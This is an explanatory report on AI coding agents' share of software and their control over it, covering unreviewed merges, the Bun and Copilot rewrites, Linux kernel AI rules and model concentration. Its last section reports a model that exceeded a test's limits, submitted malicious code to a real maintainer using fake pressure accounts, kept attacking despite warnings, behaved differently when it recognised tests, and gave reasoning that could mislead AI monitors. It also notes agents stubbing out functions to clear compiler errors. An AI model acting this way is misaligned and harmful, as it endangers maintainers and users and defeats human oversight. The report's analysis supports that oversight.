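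AI's share also grows over time. If the company in the first row keeps adding 20% to its code and deleting 10% each year, and deletes AI's lines at the same rate as people's, AI's share reaches 25% after two years and 34% after three.

Few companies now start with no AI-written code, so the real share is higher than the formula gives. But developers rewrite agents' lines somewhat sooner than lines written by people. If a fifth of AI's 15,000 lines disappeared before the end of the year, AI's share would be 11% instead of 14%.

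### Critical open-source projects

The formula treats all code alike, but some code matters much more because many other programs depend on it. AI World looked at a million open-source repositories that count as critical and found that the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, chooses the repositories on the list. The list includes Node.js and npm, which many websites rely on, as well as software from Apple and Microsoft. AI World doesn't give the foundation's criteria or explain how it detected agents. The list also covers a million repositories, so the 10% figure may be a poor guide to the few thousand projects that matter most.

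The figure seems to include pull requests that projects rejected, although AI World presents it as showing how much AI-written code reaches production. The share rejected fell over the period, which AI World takes as a sign that the extra pull requests weren't necessarily worse. Human-authored contributions also grew at first, from around 300,000 to 400,000 within a few months, then declined for two months in a row. AI World calculates that, at this pace, agents would be opening more pull requests than people within a year, though it says this seems unrealistic.

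The share is lower in a narrower set of repositories. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* covers 5,682 repositories behind the packages that other software depends on most, and counts commits rather than pull requests. The share of commits with a trace of AI use rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Nearly all of the increase came by March, after which the share stayed between 4.58% and 5.32%.

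The marked commits are also concentrated in a few repositories. Ten account for 41% of them, while about four-fifths of the repositories active that year had none. RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* found an even lower share, under 1%, in the 15 large projects mentioned earlier. RedMonk chose these projects by number of contributors and how widely they are used, giving priority to those written in the older language C. Almost half had no marked commits, though RedMonk treats its counts as a minimum.

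Over the year, 2.93% of commits to the 5,682 repositories carried marks of AI use. If those commits were of average size, and the projects added 20% to their code and deleted 10% of it, the marked work would make up about 0.5% of the code at the end of the year. Unmarked AI code could make the true share several times higher, but it would still be far below 14%.

### Which tasks agents take on

The share of code that agents write would matter less if it were mainly tests and documentation. Watanabe and colleagues' study of Claude Code, as summarized by Popescu and colleagues, found that the agent often wrote tests and documentation and refactored code. These tasks rarely change what a program does, although a mistake in refactoring can.

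Siddiq and colleagues found that about 4% of the agent pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories were related to security (1,293 of 33,596). Agents more often added tests, wrote documentation, adjusted settings or improved error handling, and most of the pull requests didn't fix a known vulnerability. Projects merged these pull requests less often than other agent work and took longer to review them. Rejection was more closely related to how complex and wordy a pull request was than to whether it mentioned a security topic.

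The 4% excludes changes that affect security but don't mention it in their titles or descriptions. Siddiq and colleagues searched titles and descriptions for security terms, then checked the results by hand. The postcode fix described earlier let attackers run code in a customer's browser, but it would not count because its description would mention only postcodes.

Agents also work on some of the most important code. In May 2025 Microsoft began testing Copilot's agent on dotnet/runtime, the core of its .NET programming platform. That repository includes the compilers that turn developers' code into working programs, so a fault there could affect software that no agent edited. In the data on critical packages, 6.84% of commits behind .NET packages carry traces of AI, the highest share of any large package collection. Without the repositories of Microsoft and its related projects, the share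 would be 0.88%.

### Rules on AI contributions

Many agent changes to open-source projects come from newcomers. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that more than 67.5% of pull requests co-written with AI came from people who had not previously owned code in the project. Most of the repositories it studied had no guidelines for coding agents.

A Linux Foundation survey from October 2026 also suggests that formal rules are uncommon. *Red Hat Funded a Report That Estimates 25% of PRs Are AI Slop* (Rudra, 2026) reports that only 35% of projects had a formal policy permitting AI contributions. The rest presumably either forbade them or had no policy. The survey estimated that a quarter of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI work. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that large projects received the most of it and that their maintainers ranked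 burnout as their top concern. Critical projects may therefore receive many more agent changes than they accept.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones, has detailed rules on using AI to write code. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they grew out of a 2025 meeting where maintainers agreed that a person must be accountable for every change and that purely machine-generated submissions weren't welcome. The kernel developer who wrote the rules down did not commit to enforcing them.

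Every Linux kernel change needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies the right to submit the code. According to the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an agent must not add this line. The person submitting the change must review all the AI-generated code, check that its license is compatible and take full responsibility for it.

An agent that finds a nontrivial bug must try to reproduce it, write a fix and check that the fix works. It must disclose anything it couldn't test, because maintainers waste time on unverified reports. Under these rules, an agent could write much of a change to the kernel and prepare the submission, but it must never send anything itself, so a person has to submit the change.

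The rules also require contributors to disclose their use of AI. When the rules first appeared, in Linux 7.0, contributors were asked to name the tool and model in an "Assisted-by" line. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, objected that this gave software companies free advertising and provided little useful information. The line now says only "LLM", short for large language model. This makes it harder for researchers to tell which agents contribute to Linux, and a search for tool or model names could miss the kernel's AI-assisted changes entirely.

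### The Bun and Copilot rewrites

During ordinary development, agents' share of existing code grows gradually, but a rewrite can raise that share within weeks because it also removes old code. If agents replace 80% of a program with the same amount of new code, they have written 80% of the result.

Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he used Claude to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Zig leaves memory management to the developer, and he chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. The work took 11 days in May 2026 and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers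 who knew the code would have needed about a year.

Before starting, Sumner and Claude wrote a guide for translating Zig into Rust, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes and another made corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once. The first complete draft didn't run, and agents had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors. They got rid of some of these errors by replacing functions with placeholders, until Sumner changed their instructions.

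Sumner merged the new code after it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks. He also read a lot of the code and checked that the reviewing agents were catching errors. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of the version users run, so the step ran only in the developers' test version.

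Claude Code began using the new code in a release on June 17, about five weeks after the merge. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in the copy of Claude Code on his computer.

GitHub rewrote the software that runs Copilot's agent more slowly, replacing one component at a time over about three and a half months and shipping 135 releases in that period, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). The AI bill was around $120,000. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the project, estimates that it would previously have taken a whole team a year or two. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) argues that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

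The GitHub rewrite produced over 800,000 lines of new code, almost the same as the roughly 780,000 lines of new Rust code in Bun's rewrite. The figure of about 535,000 lines for Bun counts its old code.

People reviewed GitHub's changes, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that nobody read all 800,000 lines. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the project used 128 pull requests. If all the new code came through them, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each. Reading one of that size would take over eight hours at five seconds per line.

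Other companies have used AI to replace old code. Engineer's Codex reports that X rebuilt its website with the help of agents in under six months. Rewrites suit agents because the existing program shows what the new one should do, which makes the result easier to check. However, old programs often have undocumented behavior that agents tend to miss.

*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* doubts that this speed is possible for old systems in general. It discusses a Microsoft job advertisement that proposed replacing a billion lines of C and C++ by 2030, with one engineer handling a million lines a month. The article calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize a multi-million-line system in months. Measured by new code, Sumner worked at about twice Microsoft's proposed pace. But he had created Bun himself, and its tests were written in a different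 language from the code he was replacing, so they also worked on the new version. A government office with a decades-old benefits system may have neither advantage.

### What the figures leave out

Most of the available figures come from public repositories and technology companies. They don't show how much code agents have written for banks, power stations or government departments. GitHub found that agents draft over 40% of pull requests. That figure probably includes some of this work in private repositories, but GitHub doesn't break it down by industry.

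Agents' share could be much lower in these places. If a bank replaces 5% of its code each year and AI writes 20% of the new code, AI would have written 1% of its code after a year. If agents rewrote the bank's payment system, the share could jump as it did at Bun, and outsiders might not find out.

Even a complete count of the code in repositories would not show what software is in use, because it would give every line the same weight no matter how many computers run it. A factory may keep the same version of its control software for years, so an agent's changes have no effect there until someone installs an update. A single change to a popular library, though, can reach millions of computers within days.

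## How much control over software infrastructure does this give AI agents?

AI agents appear to have much less control over software than their share of new code suggests. People still start most of the work, and in data from 2025 nearly all merges went through people's accounts. But between 2% and 22% of merged changes may be agent work with no recorded human review, and no published figures show how many agents can act directly on running systems.

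Control over a program can be divided into five parts, and an agent can have one without the others. The table illustrates each part using the postcode fix.

| Part of control | In the postcode example | Closest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what is built | Deciding that the bug is worth fixing | Agents opened under 1% of pull requests without a person starting the work (Faros) |
| Choosing how | Deciding which postcodes are valid | Agents drafted over 40% of pull requests (GitHub) |
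| Merge authority | Accepting the fix without anyone else's consent | 12% to 54% of merged agent changes had no recorded human review |
| Access to running systems | Installing the fix or editing the shop's database | None that covers many companies |
| Whether others can notice and undo a change | Spotting that French postcodes fail and restoring the old code | Reverts and downtime at a few companies |

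### Choosing what to build and how

The figure of under 1% depends on what counts as starting the work. A developer can set an agent to respond to every new issue and then take no part in choosing individual tasks. Researchers might disagree about whether the developer or the agent started the resulting pull requests.

Weekend activity is weak evidence about whether people start agents' tasks by hand. If office workers started every task that way, agents would open far fewer pull requests on weekends. Between May and October 2026, Copilot's daily count was 22% lower on weekends, but Claude Code's was 1% higher, according to Amplifying. Across six agents, the count was 2% lower. Scheduled jobs could explain the small overall drop, but so could people writing software in their spare time.

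How much an agent decides depends on how detailed its instructions are. If a developer writes only "fix the postcode bug", the agent has to decide which countries' postcodes to accept, whether to store the space and what to do about old orders. If the developer specifies all of this, the agent has little left to decide. GitHub's 40% counts the resulting pull request the same way in both cases, so it measures how often agents write the first draft but not how many decisions they make.

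Agents probably make more of these decisions as their tasks get longer. Anthropic reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests can measure. A developer who checks the result after 16 hours must judge many choices at once, and some of the early ones may be hard to change.

Amplifying gave Claude Code open-ended tasks in real repositories without naming any tools, then recorded which tools the agent selected and when it built its own solution instead. It also compared Claude Code's choices with Codex's in 12 categories. Such choices can matter for years, since a shop may build its accounts and refunds around the payment service its agent picks. But experiments like these don't measure how often developers leave the choice of tool to the agent, or how often they overrule it.

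### An estimate of unreviewed agent code

Merge authority is easier to study because GitHub records merges and reviews. The share of all merged changes that agents wrote and no person visibly reviewed is:

unreviewed agent share = agents' share of merged changes × no-review rate for agent changes

Suppose agents draft 40 of 100 pull requests, in line with GitHub's September figure. At LinearB's merge rates, which are much lower for agents than for people, about 13 of those 40 would merge, along with about 51 of the other 60. Agents would then account for 21% of merged pull requests. If both groups' pull requests merged at the same rate, agents' share would stay at 40%.

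The no-review rate ranges from 12% to 54%, depending on the study. Combining the two inputs gives four results.

| Agents' share of merged changes | 12% have no human review | 54% have no human review |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 2% | 11% |
| 40% | 5% | 22% |

These inputs come from different populations. GitHub's figure covers its whole platform, LinearB's merge rates cover the teams in its dataset, and the no-review rates come from public projects. The range of 2% to 22% therefore shows how uncertain the answer is, but it isn't a statistical margin of error, and the true share could lie outside it.

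The share could be above 22% because GitHub can't detect every agent and because some agents' pull requests merged more often than people's in 2025. It could be below 2% if companies review nearly all the agent work in their private repositories. The calculation leaves out changes that developers add to the main code without a pull request.

The no-review rate contributes more to the uncertainty than the merge rate. Raising the no-review rate from 12% to 54% multiplies the result by 4.5, while assuming equal merge rates instead of LinearB's doubles it. The higher results also include changes that the developer who prompted the agent may have checked carefully, because only the 12% figure counts that developer's check as a review.

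A change can also go unreviewed without the agent having the authority to merge it. Suppose a developer merges the postcode fix without opening the file. The developer could still have refused the fix, but accepted it with almost no information. Vercel, by contrast, has chosen to let an agent decide whether to merge most changes to its largest repository. Both cases count toward the no-review rate, but Vercel's agent has more control because it can merge a change that no person has decided to accept.

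### Access to running systems

An agent that can log in to a company's servers could affect the company's customers without merging any code, for example by changing a setting, deleting records or restarting a program. Whether it can do these things depends on its permissions, which companies rarely publish.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has analyzed 177,000 tools for AI agents to learn what tasks agents perform. This is useful evidence of what people equip agents to do, but companies can give the same tool very different permissions. One company might let an agent use a database tool only to read a test copy, while another lets it edit live customer records.

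In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things to track. One of them, the company's ability to oversee what agents do on its systems and to intervene, comes closer to measuring control. Outsiders could compare companies if others published the same measure, but for now it covers only Anthropic, which is unusually familiar with its own agents.

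Agents can also affect running systems through the code they write. Once the shop installs the postcode fix, the new code runs with the checkout page's permissions, which may include reading customers' addresses and sending payment requests, even if the agent itself could do neither. Limits on an agent's login therefore don't restrict what its code can do once someone installs it.

At many companies, there are few steps between merging a change and installing it. If a script installs every merged change, anyone who can merge can also release software to the public. How much an agent with merge authority controls then depends on the repository, which may hold a product used by millions of people or only an internal test page.

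### Noticing a fault and undoing it

Data on reverts and downtime are the main published evidence on whether people can correct agents' changes, but they don't include faults that nobody has noticed. Companies don't publish how long agents' harmful changes stay in use before someone finds them.

The delay matters because later changes build on earlier ones. Suppose the postcode fix also changes how the shop stores addresses. A developer who spots the problem the same afternoon can easily restore the old code. Six weeks later, the delivery system and the customer newsletter may depend on the new format, and restoring the old code would then break them.

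At the pace Anthropic reached in early September 2026, about 85,000 more changes would merge in the five days after a faulty one. Most would be unrelated to it, but a person or an agent would have to work out which ones were related.

A company can also be technically able to undo a change but have no one who understands it well enough to decide whether to. This understanding is probably weakest where agents wrote the original code, wrote the tests and investigate the failures. The team could still undo a change, but it would rely on agents' explanations of what undoing it would do.

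### Compilers and dependency bots also produce code

Compilers are a good reason not to treat writing software as controlling it. A compiler translates developers' code into instructions that a processor can run. If researchers counted those instructions instead of lines of source code, compilers would have written most of the world's software. Few people would say that compilers control it, because the developers' code determines what the programs do.

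Dependency bots also show that a tool can open many pull requests without controlling what they contain. In Amplifying's June samples, these bots opened nearly as many public pull requests as agents did, but the people who maintain the packages decide what goes into the updates.

On this view, agents are another tool. People decide what they want, agents write the code, and people can reject the code or revert it later. A company that dislikes its agents' work can stop using the agents.

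The comparison with compilers has an important weakness, however. A programming language has rules that define what each line means, so developers can show that a compiler has a bug when the compiled program breaks those rules. No such rules define what "fix the postcode bug" means, so the agent has to fill in what the request leaves out, and two capable agents may do so differently. One agent's fix might accept only British postcodes, while the other's might accept any text.

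An agent's discretion varies by task. Claude's rewrite of Bun resembled compiling, since the old program and its tests already defined most of what the new one should do. A one-sentence request for a new loyalty program leaves the agent far more to decide, including who qualifies, what points are worth and which data the shop keeps.

Dependency bots are also a less reassuring comparison than they first seem, because a team that merges an update usually accepts code from strangers without reading all of it. Companies therefore had incomplete control over their software before agents arrived, and agents add to that problem. Comparing agents with a past in which someone understood every line would be misleading.

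People who worry about agents' control also argue that few developers could now rebuild what agents wrote. The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, but no one has tested how many teams could rebuild their agents' work. Many teams couldn't rebuild their older systems, because the people who wrote them have left.

Teams also rarely need to rebuild a program from nothing, because people can still read and edit the code. A more practical test is whether the team could keep the program working if its agents became unavailable. An engineer who merges eight times as much code with Claude as before might then have to return to roughly the old pace while maintaining a much larger program. The company could still turn the agents off, but that would become harder every year.

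Discretion and dependence are good reasons to think that agents have more control than compilers do, but the percentage of code that agents write doesn't measure that control. An agent that writes 80% of a program from a detailed specification may have less influence over it than an agent that writes the 5% that determines who can see customers' data.

### How much of Anthropic's work does Claude lead?

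Anthropic's figures suggest that an AI agent can write most of a company's code without leading most of its work. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. But Claude "led" only 26% of research and development, according to the index of AI-led work in the company's September figures, and none of the work measured was fully autonomous.

If writing the code amounted to directing the work, these percentages should be much closer. The comparison isn't exact, because one is a percentage of lines of code and the other a percentage of work. Building a model also involves more than coding. Anthropic divides it into research and engineering, and engineering includes setting up infrastructure and overseeing training as well as coding. If a person designed an experiment and Claude wrote nearly all the code for it, the experiment would still be the person's.

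The index mainly concerns decisions about what to build and how, so the 26% also doesn't show who has the authority to merge code or can change running systems. A person might lead a project and let agents merge every change. Another project might run mostly on Claude's initiative but require two people to approve each change.

Claude produced most of the ratings behind the index, which makes the 26% less certain. The direction of any bias is unclear. A model reading a project's records might credit Claude with an idea that two engineers had discussed over lunch. It might also give too much credit to the engineer who assigned the task, because that engineer's name is on it. Either error could affect many ratings in the same way, so rating more projects wouldn't remove it.

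METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a related question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research, using access that most outsiders don't have. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster.

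METR's assessment of speed can't confirm the 26% figure for leadership, because a team could work twice as fast with Claude while people made every important decision. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access similar to its own risk assessors' and have them monitor measures such as this index. Until those evaluators do so, the 26% is best treated as a rough estimate by the company and its own model.

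The estimate is rough, but even fairly large errors in the ratings wouldn't close the gap between 26% and over 80%. Anthropic also uses agents more than almost any other company, so Claude's role there is probably larger than the role agents have at a typical company. Still, leading a quarter of the research and development at a major AI company is already far more than a compiler does.

### Two companies' models write most agent code

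Agents' millions of choices matter more if the same few models make them, since a model can repeat the same preference or mistake at thousands of companies. If the choices have nothing in common, they don't add up to control in any one direction.

In late October, Claude Code opened about three-quarters of the public pull requests that Amplifying could link to six leading agents. According to Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, it was also the most common agent in July in several programming languages, including Swift and TypeScript, which is widely used for websites.

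Downloads suggest a more even split. In the same index, Codex had 10.9 million downloads a week from npm, a service that distributes software packages, and Claude Code had 8.2 million. Together they made up 77% of the downloads of the 13 tools listed. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automatic systems may install the same tool many times a day. The npm counts also leave out people who install Claude Code directly, the method Amplifying lists as preferred.

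Spending shows a similar pattern. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports estimates from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Claude Code and Codex took $24.0 billion of the $34.0 billion that businesses spent on AI coding in 2026, or about 70%. Independent companies, led by Cursor, Cognition and Factory, took $10.1 billion. These amounts add up to the whole market, so it is unclear where Menlo counted GitHub Copilot.

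The models may be more concentrated than the products, because one company's coding tool can run on another company's model. Menlo estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models. As a rough illustration, if 86% of the independent companies' coding business also ran on those two developers' models, about 96% of all spending on AI coding would go to products that use them. The real share could be lower, since Menlo's 86% covers all uses of language models, not just coding, and some coding tools use their own models.

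Concentration mainly makes flaws appear everywhere at once, and doesn't necessarily increase their average number. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing the postcode fix in a way that lets attackers in, and writes it the same way for every shop. If all shops use that model, there is a 10% chance that all of them are vulnerable. If ten independent models each served a tenth of the shops, and each had the same 10% chance of the flaw, a tenth of shops would still be vulnerable on average, but the chance that half or more were vulnerable would be less than 0.2%.

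Real models often make the same security mistakes, so using ten of them would protect the shops less than this calculation suggests. But a real model also doesn't give every shop the same code, so shops using the same model are less likely to share a flaw than the calculation suggests.

Having few model developers makes some problems easier to fix. If Anthropic discovers that Claude handles postcodes unsafely, it can correct the model for all its customers. But the correction applies only to new code, so thousands of shops would still be running the old code, and many might not know that an agent wrote it.

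The companies that train the models also gain influence. A company could make its agents favor a particular database or cloud service, or refuse certain kinds of work. It could also raise prices or withdraw a model that customers rely on. An intruder who secretly altered a popular model might be able to spread unsafe code much more widely than by attacking one software company. The pull request studies contain no sign of any of this, but they weren't designed to look for it.

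Customers' tests and reviewers would probably catch a sudden, obvious change in the code agents write. A small preference would be harder to notice, because each customer sees only its own projects. So some of the control that people attribute to agents may belong to the few companies that train them.

### A maintainer refuses malicious code

In July 2026, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The agent was Anthropic's Mythos 5, which UK AISI was testing on a security exercise that was supposed to stay within a simulated network.

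The maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, adds that a member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

UK AISI had set unusual conditions, giving the agents internet access and turning off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse to see what the models could do. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found actions outside the test's limits in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. The other involved an OpenAI model. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules.

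The incident shows that a maintainer's power to refuse a merge can be an effective safeguard even when an agent writes the code, argues for it and invents supporters. It also shows that agents can use pull requests for deliberate attacks, so a project can't assume that bad agent code is always accidental.

One refusal can't show how reliable maintainers are in general. A tired volunteer with 50 pull requests to read might have accepted the same code, and even an attentive one might have accepted a less suspicious change. UK AISI concluded that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. The incident also doesn't show what would happen in projects where nobody reviews agents' changes, and an agent that already has merge authority wouldn't need to persuade anyone.

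It took longer to notice the behavior than to refuse the code. The unsanctioned actions took place between July 25 and July 28, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. The team stopped the tests within an hour. The exercise had no monitoring designed to catch an agent going out of bounds in real time. UK AISI has since said it is adding this.

Researchers at the institute then tested whether the behavior was a one-off. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which no real project was at risk. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or less.

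The low rates may not mean that the newer models are safer in ordinary use. They recognized more often that researchers were testing their behavior, and a model may behave better when it recognizes such a test. GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain because its written reasoning stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network.

Instructions helped but did not always work. In a reconstruction of the July incident, the researchers added a statement that the maintainer was a real person and an explicit warning not to attack. Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 runs. In versions without the warning, it often continued even though, when asked separately, it said that an attack would harm real people.

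Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that its targets were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this could make agents harder to monitor, because an AI monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept such reasons. The maintainer in July judged the submitted code and the accounts promoting it without seeing any of the agent's reasoning.
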